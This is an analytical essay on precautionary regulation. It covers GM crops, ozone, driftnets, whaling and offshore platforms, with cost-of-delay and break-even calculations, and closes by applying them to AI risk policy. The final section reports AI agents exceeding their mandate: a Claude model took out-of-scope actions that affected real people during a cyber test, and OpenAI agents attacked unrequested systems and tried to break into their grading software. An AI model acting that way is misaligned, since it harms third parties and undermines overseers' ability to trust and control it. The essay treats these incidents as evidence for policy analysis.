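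A 1999 laboratory study suggested that pollen from Bt maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars, but field research soon showed that few caterpillars would encounter enough pollen to be harmed. However, the caterpillars eat only milkweed, and weedkillers used on crops engineered to tolerate them removed most of the milkweed from Midwestern maize and soybean fields. Scientists still disagree about how much this contributed to the butterfly's decline. If it contributed a lot, critics were right that GM crops endangered monarchs, but the harm came from the loss of milkweed rather than from pollen.

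Genes have also escaped, as critics predicted. A GM grass intended for golf courses spread from trials in Oregon in 2003, and no one has managed to remove it. GM oilseed rape grows wild along roads in North Dakota. The National Academies committee found no case where such an escape had harmed the environment. The spread can be irreversible, which is what matters for option value, but the known damage is slight.

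The environmental evidence only partly supports the moratorium. Some of the feared harms were real, but they came mostly from one trait and how farmers used it. Governments could have required refuges or limited repeated spraying, as some did. The moratorium halted every application, including those for crops that raised none of these problems.

### Putting a price on the delay to Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body converts to vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated what India lost by not introducing the rice in 2002.

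The estimate uses a pessimistic forecast from an earlier study, in which Golden Rice would save about 204,000 healthy life years annually, only about 9 percent of those India was losing to vitamin A deficiency. Over ten years of delay, about 2 million life years were lost, or 1.4 million after discounting at 3 percent a year. At a deliberately low value of $500 per life year, the discounted loss was roughly $700 million.

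They also calculated how large an irreversible cost the government would have had to fear for waiting to make sense:

G* = N × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h)

Here N is the net benefit of an immediate launch, $2.76 billion, and μ is the discount rate. They set h, the chance that the truth about the feared cost emerges in any given year, at 0.1, so the government expects to wait ten years. They set q, the probability that the fear proves groundless, at 0.5. The fraction comes to 0.61, so G* is about $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over a decade.

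Wesseler and Zilberman treat this sum as a measure of the opposition's power. The formula is better for estimating how large a feared cost could justify a delay than for explaining what caused one. It also counts the full feared cost against an immediate launch, even though that cost has only an even chance of being real. If G* is the size of the damage rather than its expected value, the threshold should be twice as high, at $3.4 billion.

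The bigger weakness is the starting date, because nobody had a rice worth planting on a large scale in 2002, although Wesseler and Zilberman say that regulation was the main obstacle. The first version contained 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. Researchers did not announce the much richer rice, with up to 35 micrograms per gram, until 2005. Breeders then spent years on a line that yielded less than local varieties in Philippine field trials. In 2017 Indian scientists working with the same line found that the inserted DNA had disrupted a gene the plant needs for normal growth. The developers had by then switched to another line, but they did not apply to the Philippine authorities for field trials and for permission to use it as food until February 2017.

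Regulation probably contributed to those problems. Strict rules on outdoor trials make it expensive to test many lines at once, so breeders may have found a bad line later than they otherwise would have. Nobody has separated the two causes. The 1.4 million life years are a reasonable estimate of what a good Golden Rice might have saved in India in that decade, but much of the loss would have happened even without opposition.

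### Delayed crops in five African countries

The 2017 study by Wesseler and colleagues covers crops that resist insects or disease. They used a model of supply and demand to estimate what farmers and consumers lose when approval is delayed, assuming that adoption would level off at 40 percent after 20 years. They added the value of better nutrition, counting $1,000 for each child who would no longer be stunted, meaning abnormally short for their age because of poor food or health. The ranges below reflect two ways of estimating how much extra food reduces stunting.

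| Country | Crop | Cost of a one-year delay ($ million) | Cost of a ten-year delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benin | Cowpea | 2.0–2.4 | 17–20 |
| Niger | Cowpea | 14.8–14.9 | 124–126 |
| Nigeria | Cowpea | 33.1–46.6 | 279–392 |
| Kenya | Maize | 21.9–49.8 | 184–419 |
| Uganda | Cooking banana | 57.0–97.4 | 479–819 |

The researchers estimated that each year of delay in Nigeria would also lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. The range is wide because the death toll depends on how many farmers adopt the crop, how quickly they do so and how the researchers convert food into nutrition. They used maximum adoption rates of 40, 80 and 100 percent. Counting only the calories in cowpeas, and not the protein, may make the estimate too low. The researchers also assumed that people would eat 25 percent more cowpea, although the yield gain they cite is 12.5 percent, which seems to make the estimate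 too high.

The estimate for Uganda is the least convincing. Wesseler and colleagues calculate that a disease-resistant banana could have saved between 500 and 5,500 lives if Uganda had introduced it in 2007. But field trials only began that year, and few crops reach farmers in the same year as their first trial. The researchers could not establish what happened to the banana after that.

The 2017 study forecast that Nigerian farmers would have the cowpea that year, subject to approval. Nigeria's regulator approved it around the start of 2019, and farmers began planting in June 2021, according to *Opportunities for Orphan Crops*. More than two years of the four-year gap came after the safety approval, while breeders registered the variety and multiplied seed. Both papers estimate a substantial gain for Nigeria, but they differ on its size and on who receives most of it. The 2017 study estimated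 about $710 million before counting nutrition, with two-thirds going to consumers, while the later paper estimates $336 million, with over three-quarters going to farmers.

Some of these economists are also advocates. Wageningen University's press release for the African study, *Unjustified delays in approving biotech crops take thousands of lives* (2017), has a much firmer headline than the research, although the text includes the qualifier that the lives are lost "theoretically". In it, the lead author Justus Wesseler suggests that faster approvals might even reduce migration to Europe. But Wesseler's results do not always favour the technology. The sugar beet study, which Wesseler also worked on, found that the EU moratorium could be justified if people's fears about the crop were valued at about €1 per household. The models are also open enough for anyone to change the assumptions.

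### Yields lost to cultivation bans

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring harvests where farmers already grow GM crops. Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, compared yields across countries, crops and years. If GM seed raises yields, crops with GM varieties should improve faster than other crops, but only in countries that allow GM seed. They found this pattern, especially in poor countries. They estimate that without GM crops the world would have needed 3.4 percent more cropland to produce its 2019 harvest, and that bans have held the worldwide gain from GM crops to a third of what it could have been.

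The last figure assumes that countries with bans would gain about as much from the crops as similar countries that allow them. That may be too optimistic, because countries with the worst pest problems had the most reason to allow the crops. The National Academies committee found no sign that GM traits had sped up the growth of American yields. The two findings are compatible if the crops help most where farmers had struggled to control pests.

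The most direct evidence on the cost of delay comes from Bangladesh, which allowed Bt eggplant in 2013, three years after India had blocked it. In *The Impacts of GM Foods*, Akhter Ahmed and colleagues (2021) gave about 1,200 farmers either the Bt variety or the same eggplant without the gene, choosing villages at random. The Bt farmers harvested about 50 percent more and spent over a third less on pesticides. This trial is better evidence than surveys of farmers who chose GM seed for themselves, because farmers who pay for expensive seed may be better farmers anyway. The Philippine data that ISAAA cites for a 30 percent gain from Bt maize have this problem. The trial covered only one crop and one season, but it measured a benefit that Indian farmers went without.

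### Where Golden Rice stands now

In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially, according to the International Rice Research Institute, which helped develop it. Pilot planting began in 2022. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit after a petition by Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists. The judges also stopped the release of Bt eggplant. The Inquirer reported that they cited the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects of both crops.

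PhilRice, the government institute that developed the rice with IRRI, appealed to the Supreme Court. In 2025, the legal review *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts* described the ruling as apparently suspended during the appeal. But Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), which draws on a US government report from that December, says the ban remained in force and that even public projects to support the two crops had stopped.

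The judges' phrase also appears in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone protection. The judges went further and used it to overturn a permit that regulators had granted after a safety review. No crop could meet a requirement of full certainty, and the Philippines does not apply one consistently. Its farmers grow 741,000 hectares of GM maize, and in April 2026 regulators approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that Masipag wants that approval suspended too. The network objects to weak monitoring and argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which new seeds will not fix.

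*Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* reports that vitamin A deficiency affects 15.5 percent of Filipino children under five, about 2 million, and that the rate has not improved significantly in a decade despite vitamin capsules and fortified food. A cup of cooked Golden Rice would supply 30 to 50 percent of a young child's average requirement. It is not known how many families would eat the rice, and any estimate of lives lost in the Philippines depends on an assumption about this. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) summarises a survey of 333 Filipino adults, whose willingness depended most on reliable information and on whether they expected to find the rice in shops.

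### The EU's partial reversal in 2026

On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved new rules for plants made with "new genomic techniques", chiefly gene editing. The Council of the European Union's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) records that the law counted as adopted because Parliament made no amendments. Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court had ruled that edited plants were subject to the same rules as other GMOs.

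The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains the two categories in the new law.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | Few, limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | Larger or more complex changes |
| Before sale | Developer proves that the plant qualifies | Full risk assessment and authorisation |
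| Labels | Seed bags only, plus a public database | Full labelling and tracing |
| National cultivation bans | No opt-out under GMO rules | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A plant that tolerates a weedkiller or produces a known insecticidal substance cannot enter category 1, however small the change to its DNA. Regulators can also take emergency measures against a category 1 plant that is likely to pose a serious risk.

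EU lawmakers have conceded that using a laboratory technique does not in itself justify a full safety review. This weakens the case for part of the original policy, since the moratorium stopped every application regardless of the plant's traits. It is also consistent with the Commission's 2010 finding that the method is no riskier than ordinary breeding.

Lawmakers have not conceded that the moratorium was a mistake. The crops it delayed mostly contained genes from other species, and such crops still need full approval today. Gene editing of this kind barely existed in 1998, so lawmakers then were judging a different product. The current lawmakers also excluded weedkiller tolerance and insecticidal traits from category 1, so the two traits with the most disputed environmental record remain under the stricter rules.

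The new rules are still inconsistent about risk. European farmers already grow weedkiller-tolerant sunflowers and oilseed rape bred with older methods. These plants can encourage resistant weeds just as a GM crop can, but they need no GMO approval. Golden Rice, which has neither of the excluded traits, would still need a full review because it contains genes from other species.

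## What success rate the cases support, and how far it can guide a decision

The four regimes have very different records, and the verdict on each can depend on whether we ask about the harm or about the restriction's effect or cost. In the table, high confidence means that new evidence is unlikely to change the answer.

| Regime | Was the feared harm real? | Did the restriction prevent it? | Was it worth its cost? |
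|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes (high) | Largely, once governments had tightened it (high) | Yes (high) |
| Driftnets | Yes, for at least one species of dolphin (moderate) | Probably, since most of the fishing stopped (moderate) | Probably (low) |
| Radioactive waste | Not for people (high); unclear for seabed animals (low) | There was little harm to prevent (high) | Not as a health measure (high); perhaps as a matter of fairness (low) |
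| GM crops | Not for food (high); partly for the environment (moderate) | Partly, where governments banned planting (low) | Probably not (low in Europe, moderate in poor countries) |

Ozone and driftnets count as successes on the question of harm, and radioactive waste counts as a miss. GM crops are the hardest to place, but it seems fairer to count them as a miss because the restrictions stopped harmless crops along with the troublesome ones. That makes two successes in four cases. Counting by whether each restriction's benefits outweighed its drawbacks gives the same total, but with much less confidence.

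### How little four cases prove

Suppose the four regimes are a random sample from a large pool of similar restrictions, and an unknown share of the pool, p, dealt with a real danger. A common starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely before we look at any cases. If s of n cases dealt with a real danger, the probability of each value of p becomes proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the expected value of p is (s + 1)/(n + 2). We can then find a range that contains p with 95 percent probability.

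| Successes in four cases | Estimated success rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| One | 33 percent | 5–72 percent |
| Two | 50 percent | 15–85 percent |
| Three | 67 percent | 28–95 percent |

Two successes in four cases are compatible with governments being right anywhere from about one time in seven to about six times in seven when they act early.

Changing the verdict on one regime moves the estimated success rate by 17 percentage points. Someone who cares mainly about farmland wildlife could count the GM restrictions as a success, and someone who trusts the higher estimates of dolphin numbers could count the driftnet ban as a failure. Arguments about the burden of proof do not affect the estimate, because they concern how governments should decide rather than how past cases turned out.

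A larger sample narrows the interval only slowly. Mazur judged 18 of 31 technology warnings valid, a rate of 58 percent, and the same calculation gives an interval of about 41 to 74 percent. But few of those warnings led to an international restriction. We would need nearly a hundred cases to estimate a rate near 50 percent to within ten points either way, and states have probably never adopted that many international restrictions of this kind.

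### Missing cases

People study these four cases because they are famous or still in dispute, which breaks another of the calculation's assumptions, that nobody chose the cases for being interesting. A restriction that everyone accepted, or one that lapsed unnoticed, is much less likely to appear in a comparison. Neither the ignored warnings that the European Environment Agency studied nor the alleged overreactions that Hansen and Tickner checked were random samples.

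Warnings that never produced a treaty are missing too, and whaling before 1982 shows how many there can be. *The International Mismanagement of Whaling* (van Drimmelen, 1991) lists the advice scientists gave from 1949 to 1979 to the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whale hunting. They repeatedly recommended smaller catches, and proposed a ten-year moratorium in 1972, 1973, 1978 and 1979. Whaling countries most often objected that the data were too uncertain to justify a restriction, an argument they made in 19 of those 31 years. Whale populations declined over the same period. A list of restrictions would count the eventual moratorium as one success and leave out three decades of inadequate limits.

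Some treaties also leave out the industries that would resist most. The London Convention does not cover waste from offshore oil and gas production. *Greenpeace and the Dumping of Wastes at Sea* (Parmentier, 1999) describes an attempt to end that exemption when the parties negotiated a new protocol in 1996. Countries that had hardly taken part in the convention's work came to the final meeting and threatened to stay out if the protocol covered the industry, and the exemption stayed. Parmentier ran Greenpeace's campaign against dumping, so this is one side's account, but the exemption is in the text of both treaties.

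States seem to agree most easily to restrictions that are cheap to comply with. Substitutes for CFCs were already being developed, the driftnet fleets were already shrinking, and most nuclear countries had stopped dumping waste at sea or had never started. The sample is therefore weak evidence about expensive restrictions. It may also overstate how often early warnings are right, because it includes only warnings backed by enough evidence to persuade many governments to adopt a treaty.

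### Four more cases

Including more cases might reduce the uncertainty. The obvious additions are the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, the 1991 ban on mining in Antarctica, the 1998 ban on abandoning oil platforms in the north-east Atlantic and the 2018 agreement on Arctic fishing.

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, two of the reasons were that members could not agree on limits because the science was uncertain, and that they disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Whaling had certainly harmed the large whales. They typically bear one calf every three or four years, and whalers had killed them much faster than they could breed. This was so well established by 1982 that the moratorium was hardly precautionary for those species.

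The moratorium was precautionary for minke whales, which are smaller and more numerous. Van Drimmelen reports that the best estimate of the Antarctic population fell from over 400,000 to about 250,000 in 1984 only because scientists had changed their methods and assumptions. The moratorium counts as a success overall, but someone could reasonably exclude it from the sample or score the minke ban separately.

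The platform ban grew out of a dispute over the Brent Spar, an oil storage buoy that Shell planned to sink in the deep Atlantic in 1995. Greenpeace activists occupied it, and Shell gave up the plan. Greenpeace had said the buoy might still hold up to 5,000 tonnes of oil, but later admitted its estimate was wrong. The British government asked an independent group of scientists to examine the case. According to Times Higher Education (1996), they found that sinking large structures like the Brent Spar would have a small global impact, with appreciable local effects only within a few square kilometres. They neither recommended nor rejected deep-sea disposal, and they criticised officials for paying too little attention to conditions on the deep seabed. FRS, the Scottish fisheries research agency, called the likely impact negligible.

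Three years later, governments prohibited companies from dumping disused installations in the north-east Atlantic or leaving them in place, with exemptions for some very large ones. *Is OSPAR 98/3 science-based politics or politics-based science?* (2024) examines 49 studies and argues that the ban now does harm. Animals have settled on the platforms' steel bases, which work as artificial reefs, so removing the bases destroys habitat. Removing the 306 steel bases in British waters would cost £4 billion to £5 billion, and taxpayers bear about 40 percent of the country's decommissioning costs through tax relief.

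The review focuses mostly on possible benefits of the structures, such as more habitat and protection from trawling, so it is more likely to find reasons to leave them than to remove them. It also says that nobody can yet determine their effect on a whole region's productivity, and that non-native species use them to spread. The ban is probably a miss on environmental harm, with moderate confidence for sinking the Brent Spar and low confidence for leaving platforms in place.

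The other two cases cannot be scored. In 1988 the countries that govern Antarctica adopted a mining convention, assuming that mining might be compatible with protecting the environment. Australia announced the next year that it would not sign, France joined it in proposing a ban, and in 1991 the same group of countries prohibited mining altogether, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. Nobody was mining there, so researchers cannot measure the effects of an Antarctic mine.

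The Arctic agreement has the same problem. David Balton, who chaired the negotiations, explains in *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working* (2026) that nobody has ever fished commercially in the central Arctic Ocean, because ice covered it all year until recently. He thinks the agreement may be the best example of precaution in international law. It may well be, but we cannot yet say whether fishing would have done serious damage. Both bans have probably cost little so far, since no industry had to close.

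Adding the two cases that can be scored gives three successes in six. The estimate stays at 50 percent, and the interval narrows slightly, to 18–82 percent. The estimate would be 60 percent if the two unscored cases were both successes, and 40 percent if both were failures. Any such count will usually exclude bans on activities that have not begun, although these are the purest examples of acting early. The success rate therefore describes restrictions on activities that people had already tried, and may not apply to a government that acts before anyone has started.

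### The break-even probability

A government doesn't need to be right most of the time for early action to be worthwhile. Suppose that a restriction costs C whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, which has probability p, the activity would do harm H, and the restriction would prevent a share e of it. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pH. Restricting the activity has an expected loss of C + p(1 − e)H. The restriction is the better choice when its expected loss is smaller, which means:

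p > C/(eH)

If C is 1, H is 20 and e is 0.8, the government should act when the probability of harm is above 6.25 percent. If H is 2, the threshold is 62.5 percent. In the first case, a policy of restricting such activities could do more good than harm overall even if nine in ten of them turned out to be harmless.

The formula also shows when a record like that of the four regimes would settle a decision. If the harm that a restriction would prevent is more than about seven times the restriction's cost, restricting is better at every success rate between 15 and 85 percent. If the harm is less than about 1.2 times the cost, waiting is better throughout that range. The success rate matters only between these two thresholds, and even there it is a starting estimate that should be adjusted for evidence about the particular activity.

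The harm a restriction prevents and the benefits it gives up can be much more uncertain than the success rate. The 15–85 percent interval for the success rate spans a factor of about six, while the estimated deaths from delaying Nigeria's GM cowpea by one year ranged from 100 to 3,000, a factor of 30. A government deciding whether to restrict such a crop would probably learn more from a better estimate of the benefits it would give up than from another historical case.

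Ozone is an easy case by this test. The EPA's 1988 estimates put the treaty's cost to the United States at $21 billion and its benefits at $3.6 trillion, so the threshold was about 0.6 percent. No serious scientist thought the chance that CFCs would destroy ozone was that low. For packaged radioactive waste, the estimated harm to people was so small that it would have been a weak health reason for a ban even if it had been certain.

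The 1976 swine flu programme was a confirmed false positive, but it may still have passed the test. Officials expected to spend $135 million on vaccination. Hansen and Tickner report that the 1968 pandemic had cost $3.9 billion and the 1957 pandemic $7 billion. If vaccination could prevent half the damage of a pandemic like the one in 1968, it was worth its cost when the chance of an epidemic was above about 7 percent, and many experts thought the chance was higher than that. At twice the planned cost, which is closer to the final bill for the programme and the lawsuits, the threshold would have been about 14 percent.

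This calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing, and leaves out storing the vaccine, which one adviser suggested. Storing it would have cost nearly as much but avoided the cases of nerve disease. By some accounts, officials discussed that option during a break in the committee's meeting and rejected it because distribution would take too long. They had some reason to worry, since only about a quarter of the 1957 vaccine had reached people before the large outbreaks began. Likewise, if a measure cheaper than a ban would prevent most of the harm, as lower nets might have done for dolphins, the government should compare the extra cost of the ban with the extra harm it prevents.

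C also depends on how long a mistaken restriction lasts. Let k be the share of C that people pay if the activity turns out to be harmless and the government lifts the ban early. The condition becomes:

p > kC/(eH − (1 − k)C)

With C = 1, H = 2 and e = 0.8, the threshold for a permanent ban is 62.5 percent. It falls to 25 percent if governments lift a needless ban early enough to avoid four-fifths of its cost. How well a regime corrects its mistakes can therefore matter more than its past success rate.

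### How governments revised the restrictions

| Restriction | Scheduled review | What a change requires | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | At least every four years | Consensus or a vote; no new ratification for tighter limits | Repeated tightening |
| Radioactive waste | Every 25 years | Amendment by the parties | No state proposed a change |
| EU moratorium on GM crops | None | Political agreement among EU governments | Ended in 2004; looser rules for some gene-edited plants in 2026 |
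| Commercial whaling | By 1990 | Three-quarters of votes | Proposal to lift it failed in 2005 |
| Disused oil platforms | In 2003, then regularly | Decision by the OSPAR countries | Pressure for fewer exemptions |
| Antarctic mining | At any leading member's request after 2048 | Unanimity until then; strict voting and ratification rules afterwards | No change |
| Arctic fishing | At least every two years | Ban expires unless the parties extend it | First term runs to 2037 |

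The ozone treaty has by far the best record of revision. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from seven meetings, beginning in 1990. New limits can take effect quickly. One set, agreed in September 1997, took effect six months after the United Nations notified the parties.

But the ozone parties mostly used this system to tighten limits. The evidence of harm was growing, and companies that had invested in substitutes had little reason to defend CFCs. The treaty is good evidence that governments can strengthen a restriction that is too weak, but it doesn't show whether they would have lifted it as readily if the danger had proved imaginary.

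The whaling moratorium is a better test of that, because its members promised from the start to reconsider it. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* required a comprehensive assessment by 1990 and allowed for other catch limits. The commission's scientists then spent more than eight years developing a method for setting safe catches for plentiful stocks, and the commission accepted it.

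Members nevertheless kept the ban while they argued about inspection, costs and animal welfare. In 2004 the chairman proposed a gradual return to whaling, at first only in national waters, with observers on boats and DNA records to help detect illegal or unreported catches. Some governments objected to linking these safeguards to the end of the moratorium. In 2005 Japan's proposal to end the ban lost by 23 votes to 29, short of a simple majority as well as the three-quarters required. The working group declared an impasse the following year. The three-quarters rule, which had made whaling hard to restrict for decades, also made the ban hard to remove.

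A restriction is also hard to revise if new evidence does not affect the reason for it. According to Parmentier, the last expert panel on radioactive waste stressed that waste dumped at sea can cross borders and is difficult to monitor or retrieve. This would still be true if scientists proved that the doses were negligible, so it is unsurprising that no state proposed a change when the first 25 years were up.

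Governments regularly review the platform ban, but they designed the reviews to tighten it. OSPAR Commission's *OSPAR Decision 98/3 on the Disposal of Disused Offshore Installations* (1998) told members to consider amendments in 2003 and regularly after that. The aim, which ministers reaffirmed in OSPAR Commission's *Disposal of Disused Offshore Installations* (2025), is to reduce the exemptions as far and as fast as possible. Countries have granted only ten so far. There is no obvious way for such a review to take account of a study showing that a platform base is a valuable reef.

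British regulators have treated a narrower rule differently. Since the 1980s they have required companies to cut the steel legs of platforms three metres below the seabed so that fishing nets do not snag on them. The UK Government's *Derogation methodology under OSPAR Decision 98/3, and associated policy changes* (2025) proposed letting companies cut most legs at the seabed, because fishing gear and charts had improved. Because the rule had a specific purpose, officials could ask whether it still served it. They did not reconsider the general aim of a clear seabed, and the same document set out a stricter test for exemptions.

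The EU's policy on GM crops had no schedule for review. Governments changed it after new legislation, a trade dispute and, much later, the arrival of gene editing. They can correct a policy without a review clause, but in this case even a partial reversal took 28 years.

These cases suggest that correction is most likely when experts report often, governments can act on the findings without a near-unanimous vote, and the restriction has a purpose that evidence can test. With so few regimes, this pattern is plausible but not demonstrated. None of the international bans in the table ended because a scheduled review had found the activity safe, so a government calculating a break-even probability should not assume that a mistaken ban will be short.

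The Arctic fishing agreement expires unless the parties renew it. It lasts 16 years from June 2021 and can then be extended five years at a time, according to Arctic Portal's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*. Any party can block an extension. Supporters of the fishing ban must therefore persuade every party to keep it, whereas in the IWC the opponents of the whaling ban need the votes to end it.

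An expiry date is useful only if the parties have learned enough by then. They have a joint research programme, but the CAO Fisheries Agreement's *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025) records a warning from the head of the agreement's scientific group that the programme's success depends heavily on the ships, staff and money that governments provide. The parties had also failed to agree on rules for exploratory fishing, the small trial catches that would show which fish live there. If the research falls short, they will have to decide in 2037 whether to extend the ban for lack of data or allow fishing anyway.

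## What the record implies for acting on disputed AI risk

Governments now have to decide whether to restrict advanced AI before anyone knows how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI itself. Few people deny that AI can do harm, but experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether states should limit AI development while that remains unknown.

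Much of the argument concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic, a leading AI company, judged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its own models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment as of July 2026. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that rating in October. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the rating, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic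 could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

This reassurance may not last, because developers keep making their models more capable. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, had signed the Paris Call with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they promised common evaluation methods and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build ways to shut down their models, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate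 to the risk".

The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no limit on what anyone may build. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, considers the document too weak. It is weaker than the driftnet resolutions, which were also non-binding but set a date for the fishing to stop.

### Limits now, resilience or more evidence

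In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the best-known demand for a binding limit, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. By mid-2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

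Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found modern AI, argued in September 2026 that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and then that it is safe to deploy (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Putting the burden of proof on developers in this way is strong precaution, as Sachs defines it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), proposing to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

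Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and would limit how fast AI systems may improve their successors. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei also has an obvious commercial interest in continuing. The industry is split, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

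Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case against drastic restriction in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. Like Wildavsky, they would rely on resilience, along with familiar controls such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They argue that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those developers' defences. They wrote before the incidents of 2026, which weaken the case that familiar controls are enough, although the incidents did little lasting damage.

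Other researchers argue about how much evidence a government should need. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, described an "evidence dilemma" in its first edition (2025), in which governments that act early may impose useless measures, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared or too late. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues emphasised evidence more in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), but they also want governments to help produce it, for instance by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers. The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both favour rules that make companies reveal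 more. Such rules would be useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small.

### The precedents they cite

The superintelligence statement, Bengio's speech and the Paris Declaration do not mention ozone or GM crops. People who want limits on AI more often cite industries that governments license. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres says the public trusts aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. Bengio wants frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, to be licensed as those three fields are.

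Medicine is the closest match for Bengio's proposal because drug approval already puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, though it also brings the "drug lag" that Sunstein describes. The comparison is limited because drug companies can first test a new medicine on a small group of volunteers, and a global catastrophe allows no such trial. Aviation is a weaker match because airlines became safe largely through investigators studying crashes and manufacturers fixing the faults. That history supports Bengio's call for shared incident reports more than his demand for proof of safety in advance.

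Nuclear energy is a poor example of earned trust. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and coal plants had replaced some of the lost power, which increased air pollution. Bengio also points to compulsory liability insurance in these industries. Nuclear operators must carry it, but many countries cap what they can owe, so the public would bear much of the cost of the worst accidents. Insurance would help even less in an AI catastrophe that bankrupted the insurer or left nobody to compensate.

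Bengio has also called for guardrails like those on nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Writing for the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) recalled the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control. He blames its failure on a race that neither side would leave first. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because the American and Soviet governments also disagreed about whether inspections or disarmament should come first. Negotiators would face a similar problem with AI. However, the plan is not a precedent for acting on disputed science, because the destructive power of atomic weapons was not in dispute after Hiroshima.

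Casper and colleagues use tobacco and fossil fuels to show that an industry can exploit demands for proof. They are right about both, but these are well-known cases in which a real danger was dismissed, so they do not show how often early warnings are correct. The comparison is also imperfect because the leaders of several AI companies are among those giving the warnings.

The ozone case would support a narrower claim than any of these campaigners make. Governments began with moderate cuts, kept studying the problem and tightened the rules as evidence of harm grew. Whether they could do the same with AI depends on how similar the two problems are.

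### What researchers can measure

Chemists had measured the reactions that destroy ozone years before the treaty, and were mainly unsure how much ozone would be lost. AI researchers can now observe part of the mechanism they fear. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some of the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models.

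In another case this year, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the software that graded their work. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

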